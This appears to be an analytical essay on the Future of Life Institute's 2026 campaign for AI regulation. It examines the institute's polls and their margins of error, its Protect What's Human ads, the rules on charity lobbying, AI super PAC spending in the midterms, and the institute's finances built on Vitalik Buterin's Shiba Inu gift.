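That last question is more informative than the ratings, because voters had to choose. The prohibition on superintelligence won only 43% of its comparisons and came 26th out of 33. Voters clearly found the institute's central demand less attractive than protecting children, controlling personal data or punishing executives for catastrophes, though that doesn't mean they opposed it. The ranking fits Tegmark's plan to start with child safety laws.

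### Working out the margin of error

Suppose a pollster interviews *n* people chosen at random, and a share *p* of them give a certain answer. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

It is largest when *p* is 50%, where it comes to 0.98 ÷ √*n*. For 1,004 people, that is about 3.1 percentage points.

The institute gives a margin of error of 4.7 points for the February poll. The larger figure is reasonable because the pollster weighted the answers. If a panel has too few voters without college degrees, for example, each of them counts for more than one person. Weighting makes the sample more representative, but it also increases the margin of error because a few people can have a large influence on the result. The pollster also adjusted the weights for performance on attention checks, which included questions about politicians and policies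 that do not exist.

Reversing the formula shows how much precision this cost:

(0.98 ÷ 0.047)² ≈ 435

The 1,004 interviews were about as informative as a simple random sample of 435 people. Trump voters and Harris voters each made up roughly half of the total, equivalent to a simple random sample of about 218, so results for either group have a margin of error of about 6.6 points. A margin that large is normal for a poll of this size. AP-NORC (2026), a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, reported margins of 6.0 points for Democrats and 6.1 for Republicans in its February 2026 poll of 1,156 adults.

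The institute's claim of support from both parties easily passes this test. In the 80% to 10% question, 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters chose the statement about human control. Even if the true figure for Trump voters were 6.6 points lower, it would still be about two-thirds. But the institute was wrong to call Harris voters' support only "slightly stronger", because a 16-point gap is well beyond what chance would produce in groups of this size.

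Bryson Gillette's stated margin of error for the 2025 poll, 2.2 points, is too small. The firm weighted its results, but 2.2 points is the margin for a simple random sample of 2,000 with no weighting. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67, which means that weighting multiplied the variance of its results by 1.67. This raises its margin for 1,320 adults from 2.7 points to 3.5. The same design effect would raise Bryson Gillette's margin to about 2.8 points.

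These calculations account only for random sampling error. Most web panels are made up of volunteers, and weighting cannot correct for every way volunteers differ from other people. Bryson Gillette says it selected all its respondents randomly, but people drawn at random from a volunteer panel would still not be a random sample of Americans.

Wording can matter more than either problem. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked a more neutrally worded version of a YouGov question about pausing some AI research. It found 51% in favor, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's versions. A similar drop would bring the institute's 69% for prohibiting superintelligence to around 60%, still a majority.

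### What other pollsters found

The Associated Press and NORC asked about AI again in September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). That is close to the 77% who favored human control in the institute's poll, even though the AP-NORC respondents did not have to reject an unattractive alternative.

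Two other polls offered respondents a choice more like the institute's. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, published in August 2026, found that 59% favored strict regulation and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters whether the country should develop AI carefully or advance rapidly to stay ahead of China, and about eight in ten chose careful development. Fox News drew its sample at random from a national voter file and mostly interviewed people by phone, which avoids the problem of relying on volunteers from web panels.

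In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The table compares these results with the institute's.

| Poll | More cautious choice | Less cautious choice |
|---|---|---|
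| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Humans in charge and accountable companies: 80% | Fast progress with light rules: 10% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development: about 80% | Rapid advance to stay ahead of China: about 20% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation: 59% | Minimal regulation: 25% |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Conditional prohibition of superintelligence: 69% | Disagree: 9% |
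| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause and permanent prohibition: 68% | Oppose: 25% |

The institute's finding that a majority favors caution is therefore believable, but its very low figures for the opposing view are not, because other pollsters found at least twice as much support for the less cautious choice. One reason for the gap may be that 24% of the institute's respondents were unsure about prohibiting superintelligence, compared with about 7% who took neither side in the Data for Progress poll. People who were unsure about an unfamiliar word may turn against a prohibition when they hear about an actual bill.

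Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence again in late September 2026, defining it as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of 1,000 registered voters, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) attributes the survey to the firm and does not mention the institute. The 58% is not directly comparable with the 64% from 2025, because the earlier poll also counted people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe.

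Voters may still prefer something milder than a prohibition. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that most preferred measures to deploy AI safely over either an outright ban or no regulation. The group campaigns for AI regulation, so it had little reason to understate support for tough rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute's conditional prohibition would leave most AI development alone, so voters could hold these views and still support it. But the institute never asked voters whether they would prefer mandatory safety standards to a prohibition, and most might.

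The institute's polls did not cover the rest of its program either. No question mentioned compute caps or an agreement with China, and none asked voters to choose between tool AI and AGI. The closest result was that 57% thought companies should never develop expert-level AI or should first confirm that it is safe. This majority for delaying AGI was smaller than the one for delaying superintelligence.

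Opinion also seems to have moved in the institute's direction since its first poll. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become more negative about AI after two years of becoming more positive. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an NBC News poll, taken about a week after the institute's February survey, in which 57% of registered voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. By September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Aguirre's liability rules and limits on downloadable models would address such misuse more directly than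 a ban on superintelligence would.

### Would it change anyone's vote?

Voters can agree with every principle in the declaration and still vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted in late May and early June 2026. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both expected extinction and included AI.

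It is too harsh to say that the other 25% don't care. Some may expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any politician can prevent it. Others may have picked "likely" without much thought. But voters who rank AI below every other issue are unlikely to punish a legislator for ignoring it, no matter how large a majority supports regulation.

The AP-NORC finding that eight in ten want the government to prioritize human control is consistent with this, because respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them important. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. The ratings do help the institute with the argument about China, however, because only about half of adults thought promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer thought so about competing with China.

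AI became a more prominent political issue in the months after The Argument's survey, as candidates in major races argued over data centers. A voter angry about a local data center might welcome the institute's compute caps for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party would do a better job than the other.

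## What did its advertising cost, say and achieve?

Most voters favor AI regulation, but few base their vote on it. The institute hoped to make the issue more important to voters in the 2026 elections with Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million. It launched the campaign on February 9, 2026, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The ads warn that AI could replace people, but none of the lines that the institute and reporters have published mention superintelligence. After the November midterms, the institute announced that "the pro-human movement is winning". Its allies had some successes, but a Democratic landslide explains most of the results better than AI does.

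### Eleven cents per resident

Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, wrote that the campaign "could spend up to" $8 million, starting with a six- or seven-figure sum in each state. News reports tended to omit that this was a maximum. Combs, in *'Protect what's human'*, described "an $8 million advertising blitz" the next day.

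The figure for North Carolina is firmer. The news site Cardinal & Pine reported in March that the institute was spending $1.2 million there on television, streaming and online ads. The state has about 11.2 million residents, so that is about 11 cents per person. If showing an ad a thousand times costs $30, $1.2 million buys 40 million showings, or between three and four per resident.

The five states together have about 30 million people. At North Carolina's spending per resident, the whole campaign would have cost about $3.3 million. To reach $8 million without adding states, the institute would have had to spend about 35 cents per resident in the other four, more than three times as much as in North Carolina.

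Election campaigns can cost far more. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million in Ohio trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. That is more than $5 per resident, or about 50 times the institute's rate in North Carolina, which has only slightly fewer people. Brown won anyway, and since even that much advertising can fail, 11 cents per person was unlikely to visibly change a state's politics.

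### What the ads say

The campaign's two 60-second ads, "Hands" and "Wisdom", together show farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood, children riding bikes and parents talking to their children.

The narrator of "Hands" says that "our hands built America". Tools have always made people faster and more capable, the narrator says, but none has ever taken its owner's place, because "a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work". The narrator concludes that the hands that built the country must build what comes next. The closing text reads, "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

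The other ad that Combs describes, presumably "Wisdom", is about growing up. The narrator asks whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will be able to think for themselves. Raising a child is beyond any machine, the narrator adds, and "we should have a say" in how AI develops.

"Hands" is about automation and "Wisdom" is mostly about attachment, two of the four races that Aguirre describes. Neither covers the race to superintelligence, though "Hands" comes closest with the line that "the most important intelligence is human". Hardin's launch release doesn't mention superintelligence either. It discusses lost jobs, chatbots and children, and quotes Megan Garcia, who sued an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide.

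The ads also use the word "tool" differently from Aguirre's essays, in which a tool is a kind of AI that companies should build. In "Hands", a tool is more like a saw or a plow, and AI threatens the person holding it. Viewers could easily conclude that the institute opposes AI in general. The headline on Combs's article called the campaign a blitz "against AI", although Aguirre had said in the release that it "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human". He also told Cardinal & Pine that some AI systems are useful tools and that he enjoys using them. To show this, the institute would have needed an ad of someone using AI well, such as a doctor reading a scan with its help.

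Leaving out superintelligence was probably good tactics. It fits Tegmark's plan to start with child safety, and the prohibition on superintelligence ranked low in the institute's February poll. In his interview with Cardinal & Pine, Aguirre asked for outside safety testing as a "bare minimum" before companies release AI systems.

The disadvantage is that people who support testing chatbots may still have no opinion about superintelligence. Other advertisers were more direct. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a campaign ad in Montana in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warns that AI might cause human extinction.

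### What the law lets a charity do

The institute is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so its American donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, so it cannot run ads for a candidate or give money to a committee that runs them. A charity that breaks this rule can lose its tax exemption.

The rules on lobbying are looser. A charity can choose a formula that sets its lobbying limit according to its annual spending, up to $1 million a year. No more than a quarter of that limit, and so no more than $250,000, may go toward "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about a law. Charities that don't choose the formula fall under a vaguer rule that lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of what they do.

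The institute can probably treat its ads as public education, which has no spending limit. Under the formula, an ad generally counts as grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a position on it and encourages people to act, and "Regulate AI" does not refer to a particular bill. If the ads did count, an $8 million campaign would cost 32 times the maximum. The limit may be one reason the ads are so vague. Asking North Carolinians to call their legislators about a particular chatbot bill would have given viewers something definite to do, but the cost would have counted toward the limit.

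The ban on supporting candidates also mattered, because all five states elected a US senator in 2026. In the release, Hardin complained about "Silicon Valley-anointed candidates" and promised to show how policymakers disagreed with their constituents. A charity may discuss issues in an election year, but an ad that criticizes a politician by name shortly before the vote is much harder to defend as education. The published lines from "Hands" and "Wisdom" name no politician.

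Other kinds of organization have more freedom. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as it does not give them money or coordinate its spending with them. A "social welfare" group under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no tax deduction. It usually doesn't have to name its donors publicly, so critics call its election spending "dark money".

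The AI industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, supports candidates who favor light regulation, while its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs ads about legislation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Build American AI is the closest industry counterpart to the institute's campaign.

Several super PACs also campaigned for tighter AI rules. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, traces their money mainly to Anthropic's leaders and researchers, other tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and does not name the institute among the backers. The institute and the super PACs do share an ally in the American Federation of Teachers, which endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration and helps fund a super PAC called Guardrails Alliance.

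### How the budget compares

The institute's budget was small beside the sums that other groups raised and spent to influence AI policy:

| Group | Main activity | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Issue ads for regulation | Up to $8 million | Maximum budget for Protect What's Human |
| Build American AI | Issue ads for the industry | About $50 million | Cash on hand, August 2026 |
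| Leading the Future and affiliates | Helping candidates who favor light regulation | Over $140 million | Money raised by April 2026 |
| Public First Action | Advocacy for AI safeguards | $80 million | Money raised by June 2026 |
| Industry-side super PACs | Helping or opposing candidates | $27.9 million | Spending by November 6, 2026 |
| Pro-regulation super PACs | Helping or opposing candidates | $44.4 million | Spending by November 6, 2026 |

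Some of these amounts overlap, so adding them would count money twice. The fundraising figures come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported Build American AI's cash, which was about six times the institute's maximum.

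Leading the Future had far more money than it spent on candidates. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and Gage says it finished the election with more than $20 million unspent. Super PACs that wanted tighter rules outspent the industry's side by about $16 million.

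Much of the spending went into a few contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, Leading the Future and its rival Public First had spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. That is more than two and a half times what the institute budgeted for five states. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

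The institute's most powerful allies in the election, the Public First network, relied on Anthropic, a company the institute's leaders distrust. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network, though Sledge says the company barred it from spending the money on elections. Two weeks after the vote, Tegmark and Aguirre signed the statement accusing Anthropic of a reckless attempt to gain power.

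The institute's ads were open about their subject, AI. Most of the more than 175 AI super PAC ads that researchers had cataloged by August did not discuss AI as a campaign issue, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The super PACs' message could also vary by district. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A super PAC can achieve its aim by helping a friendly candidate win on any issue, whereas the institute has to persuade people about AI.

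### Is the pro-human movement winning?

Two days after the midterms, Michael Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, gave its interpretation of the results in *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). He said voters in both "ruby red and navy blue states" had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took money from Silicon Valley without showing "pro-human credentials".

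He had some good evidence. Leading the Future picked three competitive races in the general election and lost all three. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two super PACs that attacked politicians over their ties to the AI industry, had ten different targets between them in the general election, and all ten lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

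But most of the losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Looking at candidates with unusual backers helps separate the effect of party from the effect of AI. This table uses the general election results that Gage lists for the two main networks, excluding Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
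| Public First (for regulation) | Won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | Won: Pete Ricketts. Lost: Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |
| Leading the Future (for the industry) | Won: Jared Moskowitz | Lost: Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |

Party alone would have correctly predicted 12 of these 13 results. Assuming that candidates with pro-regulation backing win and those with industry backing lose would have correctly predicted only eight. The clearest counterexample to Kleinman's claim is Florida's 25th district, where Moskowitz, backed by the industry's network, beat Singer, backed by the pro-regulation network. The loss of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, after Guardrails Alliance campaigned against him is the one result that fits Kleinman's account better than the party explanation.

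*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded the day after the election that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Polls mostly support this. Before the vote, less than 0.5% of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue, while 22% named the economy. Afterward, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI was the bottom option, at 1%, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

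An NBC exit poll seems to contradict this, since 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters can call many issues major and still name only one as the most important. Hashim and colleagues also thought that AI had a small, indirect influence by adding to worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills. Democratic campaigns evidently agreed, since technology and AI ranked sixth in their advertising spending by topic.

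Voters acted most clearly on data centers. They sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centers also helped shape key races for Congress. Kleinman's statement mentions communities that had data centers forced on them, but the February launch release did not discuss data centers. Voters who opposed a local data center because of its noise or its effect on their bills have not necessarily joined a movement against replacing people.

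The institute can argue more convincingly that its side gained influence than that it won votes. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less after seeing it fail, which would make them freer to support strict rules. That could happen even if AI changed hardly any votes.

### Did the ads make a difference?

Kleinman did not claim that Protect What's Human had affected the election, and his statement doesn't mention the campaign. The results in its five launch states don't show an effect either. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats took Senate seats from Republicans in three of them, Iowa, Maine and North Carolina, but also in four other states, Kansas, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. A Democratic victory is also a poor measure of success for a campaign that wanted to win over supporters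 of both parties.

The institute's ads also competed with many others. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run ads against tech companies or data centers. A voter in Michigan who turned against AI companies during 2026 might have been responding to any of these, to the news or to a higher electricity bill.

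New state laws would also be hard to credit to the ads, because some bills might have passed without them. According to Hardin's release, several of the five states were already considering AI laws, and large majorities of their residents already supported regulation. A legislator's statement that calls from constituents had changed their vote would be better evidence, especially if the callers had seen the ads.

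The message may have been well chosen. At the panel Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that the world was spinning faster and was "less and less in their control", rather than being angry about one specific thing AI had done. That feeling is close to the ad's line "we should have a say", though voters could have felt this way without seeing the ad.

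Researchers could test whether the ads persuade people by showing "Hands" to one randomly chosen group and an unrelated ad to another, then asking both about AI regulation. If half of the second group supported a proposal, the researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting support two percentage points higher in the first. At $2 per participant, the test would cost about $40,000, or 0.5% of the campaign's maximum budget.

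## Who pays for the campaign?

Nearly all the money behind the institute's ads, polls and staff comes from a single gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute digital tokens with a market value of $665.8 million. The institute has since moved much of the proceeds to a sister charity, the Lightcone Foundation, which returns some of it each year. Four of the institute's five directors made up Lightcone's first board, so the leaders of the campaign largely decide for themselves how much it can spend.

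### Musk and the other early donors

Elon Musk's $10 million gift in 2015 started the institute's grant program for AI safety research. The money probably didn't arrive all at once, because ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a summary of the institute's tax returns, lists only $2.1 million in income for that year. The institute's income from 2014 to 2020 totaled $13.5 million. Musk provided about three-quarters of that total if all of his gift passed through the institute's accounts.

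The EA Forum's entry on the institute lists two other early funders. Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $1.9 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Tallinn's money, gave $500,000. Tallinn has also donated to the institute himself. Fortune (2020) cites an estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019.

Even with these backers, the institute spent only $469,000 in 2020. Buterin's gift the next year was worth about 1,400 times that amount.

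### How the tokens became dollars

The tokens were Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency. Its creators had sent Buterin a huge quantity as a marketing tactic, without his asking, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy While Defending His $500M* (2026). He gave some to the institute and expected it to get only $10 million to $25 million for them, according to TodayOnChain's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group that cashed out*.

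His estimate was far below the official value because few people were trading the token. A market price is what buyers are paying for small amounts. Someone who sells a very large amount soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept less and less for the rest.

Many tokens trade through automated pools, which make the problem easy to calculate. Suppose a pool holds *Y* dollars in cash and tokens worth the same amount. In the most common design, the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars must stay constant. Someone who sells tokens with a market value of *V* then receives

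*V* × *Y* ÷ (*V* + *Y*)

If the pool holds $20 million in cash, selling $665.8 million worth of tokens at once brings in only $19.4 million, and the price falls by more than 99.9%. The seller can never get more than the $20 million in the pool.

Selling slowly works much better if new buyers keep arriving. A sale of $2 million worth of tokens to the same pool brings in $1.82 million, or 91 cents on the dollar. If buyers then restore the pool, the seller can repeat the sale the next day. Shiba Inu became far more popular during 2021, so the institute had many more buyers than Buterin had expected.

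The institute sold nearly $500 million worth of the tokens, by Buterin's account. Its 2021 tax return, as reproduced by Intellispect, shows a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets. If all of that loss came from the tokens, they were worth about $542 million to the institute, roughly in line with Buterin's figure. By either figure, the institute got at least 75 cents for each dollar of the tokens' official value, while Buterin had expected it to get no more than four cents.

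The cash itself came from people who bought Shiba Inu, most of whom had probably never heard of the institute.

### Twelve years of accounts

The table gives the institute's income, spending and total assets in millions of dollars. The figures up to 2024 are from ProPublica, and those for 2025 are from the institute's *Financial Statements*, which an outside accountant audited.

| Year | Income | Spending | Assets at year end |
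|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 2015 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 2016 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 2017 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2018 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 2019 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 549.5 | 16.1 | 537.2 |
| 2022 | −85.6 | 379.0 | 11.8 |
| 2023 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 21.3 | 17.4 | 6.3 |
| 2025 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 5.7 |

The figure for 2022 is negative because income on a tax return includes gains and losses on sales of assets. The institute's own accounts for that year also count changes in the value of investments it had not sold. They show a loss of $150.8 million, more than a quarter of everything it owned at the start of the year.

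The Future of Life Institute gave away most of the rest in 2022, when its grants to other charities totaled $372.7 million. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a page in a directory of grantmakers, lists $162.6 million to establish Lightcone and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation, another affiliate. Cause IQ lists Aguirre as the foundation's president. The other grants on Kindora's page total about $33 million, and some date from other years. At least $150 million of the 2022 grants is therefore missing from the page.

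Lightcone's tax return for 2022, which Siviq reproduces, shows that it had no employees and that its only donor was a related organization. Tegmark was president, Aguirre was secretary, Chita-Tegmark was treasurer and Tallinn was the fourth director. Krakovna was the only director of the institute who was not also on Lightcone's board.

Lightcone then began sending money back, giving the institute $4.25 million in 2023, $21.05 million in 2024 and $45.2 million in 2025, a total of $70.5 million. All other donors together gave the institute $36,821 in 2025, which covers about seven hours of its spending.

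Charities often keep an endowment in a separate organization, partly to protect it if someone sues them. But the arrangement makes the institute's finances hard to follow. Its balance sheet for the end of 2025 makes it look nearly out of money, with net assets of $4.3 million, about five weeks' spending. The institute's *Finances* page says that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between its income and its spending in 2025. The page doesn't mention Lightcone or give a figure for income.

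### What the money pays for

This table shows the Future of Life Institute's spending in millions of dollars. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from its *Audited Financial Statements*.

| Category | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Legal and professional fees | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
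| Contracts and awards | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Travel and events | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Other | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

The institute's spending on communications grew sixfold in two years, even before it launched its Protect What's Human ad campaign in February 2026. The maximum budget for those ads is larger than the institute's total communications spending in 2025.

The accounts don't separate policy work from other programs. Much of the cost of policy work must be payroll, since more than half of the current staff work on it. Siviq's copy of the 2024 tax return gives partial figures, including $1.6 million for policy work in Europe and $278,000 in lobbying fees.

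The return also lists Bryson Gillette among the institute's best-paid contractors. The firm received $1.1 million for communications services the year before it conducted the institute's first poll on superintelligence. Pollsters usually work for paying clients, but this one had also been paid to help promote its client's message. That is another reason to prefer unconnected pollsters' results where they differ from the firm's.

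Grants remain the largest expense, at 58% of spending in 2025. The biggest in 2024 was $2.5 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That grant supported several organizations, including Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI. It also supported university research on nuclear war. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received $1.5 million, and the Federation of American Scientists received $750,000 to study how AI affects global risks.

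Some of the grants went to groups with close ties to the institute's leaders. The Improve the News Foundation, which Tegmark founded, has received $8.3 million from the institute since 2021 and another $8.0 million from Lightcone. The institute also spent $1.1 million to help launch Wise Ancestors, a conservation project whose board includes Aguirre. These projects may well be worthwhile, but they have little to do with superintelligence, and an outside donor might have asked why they were a priority.

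### How long will it last?

The answer depends mainly on Lightcone. Kindora lists its assets as $174.4 million. This is probably the total for the end of 2024, because the same page includes the $21.05 million grant that the institute received that year. If Lightcone kept giving the institute as much as it did in 2025, and earned nothing on its investments, the money would last

$174.4 million ÷ $45.2 million a year ≈ 3.9 years

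and run out in late 2028. But Lightcone also supports other groups, which received about $13 million from it in 2024. Including them raises its giving to about $58 million a year, and the money then runs out at the end of 2027. Investment returns of 5% a year would add only about four to six months.

The money could run out sooner. The ads have probably increased spending in 2026. Imperigo's *Nonprofits & Foundations in Sparks, NV* lists $78.7 million for Lightcone without giving a year or explaining what the number measures. If Lightcone's assets were recently $78.7 million, they would last only about 16 months.

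The institute and its affiliates may have other reserves. In 2022, Lightcone put $10 million into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large charity. Donors to such a fund can recommend grants from it later. The institute had given the same foundation $10 million in 2021. If much of the unexplained money from 2022 is in similar accounts, the campaign could continue at its present size for several more years.

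The institute says on its finances page that Buterin's gift provides "long-term stability". A charity that wants its endowment to last forever usually spends 4% or 5% of it each year, but Lightcone gave about 26% of its assets to the institute in 2025. Spending so quickly makes sense for people who expect governments and companies to make the crucial decisions about AGI within a few years. If those decisions take longer, the institute will need new donors, and it has little recent practice at finding them. The institute says on the same page that it continually seeks to diversify its funding, but according to the auditor's report, it did no fundraising in 2025.

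### Do donors steer the institute?

The institute refuses money from governments, big technology companies and companies trying to build AGI. Musk was its first major donor, but it specifically rules out donations from his AI company, SpaceXAI, and from Anthropic. It says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

Buterin's own behavior supports this, since a donor who controlled the institute would not have needed to criticize it in public. On March 13, 2026, nine days after the institute released the Pro-Human AI Declaration, he publicly distanced himself from its strategy. He complained that it had shifted toward cultural and political action and away from the broad plan for reducing existential risks that it had when he made the gift. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* says he warned of an "authoritarian" push on AI.

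He also worries that rules meant to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons could lead to a ban on open-source AI. He prefers an approach he calls d/acc ("defensive acceleration"), which means developing open technologies that protect people, such as secure hardware and early pandemic detection.

Buterin has good reason to see a conflict with the institute's program, because Aguirre's licensing rules would in practice forbid any AGI that people can download. The institute still funds technical work, though. Its highest-paid contractor in 2024 was Mithril Security, a French company that received $1.45 million for research on the security of computing hardware. But hardware security can support either side's aims, by protecting a computer's owner from attackers or by helping a regulator control what the owner does.

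Tallinn is the one donor who clearly has influence. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page named him as the exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. The current version says that he used to donate and that the board's conflict-of-interest rules apply to him as they do to the other four directors. He also invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, so he could profit from companies that the institute wants to restrain. There is little sign that these investments have softened the institute's positions. Tegmark and Aguirre signed the November statement attacking Anthropic, though Tallinn is not on the published list of signatories.

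The larger concern is that the directors don't depend on anyone else for money. Buterin gave the tokens without conditions, so he cannot demand them back or withhold the next payment. If the public stopped donating, the institute would lose little of its funding. This independence protects it from pressure by wealthy donors, but it also means that nobody outside a very small group can make it change its policies.

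These organizations also pay some of the directors. Aguirre's pay and benefits in 2024 came to $514,000, and Tegmark received $458,000 from a related organization. Tallinn and Krakovna received nothing. According to the institute's tax return, independent board members set the pay after looking at comparable nonprofits.

### The claim that AI safety groups are a front

Some opponents of AI regulation portray safety groups as a front for a few rich donors. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* describes one such insinuation, that an AI safety group was secretly funneling money through another, and says there was no evidence for it. Transformer isn't neutral, since its publisher, Tarbell, has received money from the institute.

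The institute says in its published policy on donors that it has received more than 1,800 donations of various sizes and that no donor except Tallinn, as a director, has any say in its positions.

Critics are right that the institute depends on the wealth of very few people. The number of donations is a weak reply to them, because Buterin's gift was worth far more than all the others combined. But they are wrong to call the institute a front, at least for Buterin. A front hides who is behind it and serves their interests, while the institute names Buterin as its largest donor, and he openly disagrees with how it is using his money.

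### Have its allies received grants?

Money could also distort the campaign by making supporters look more independent than they are. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is supported by 313 organizations, and nobody appears to have published how many of them have received grants from the institute.

None of the declaration's best-known institutional backers, such as the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and Public Citizen, appears among the recipients in the institute's 2024 tax return. These groups have their own members and income, so they had little need for the institute's money.

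The most important year is 2025, when the institute was building the coalition and its grants more than tripled to $26.7 million. The audit for that year doesn't list the recipients. A researcher could compare the grants on the full tax return with the list of endorsers and check whether each grant came before or after the endorsement.

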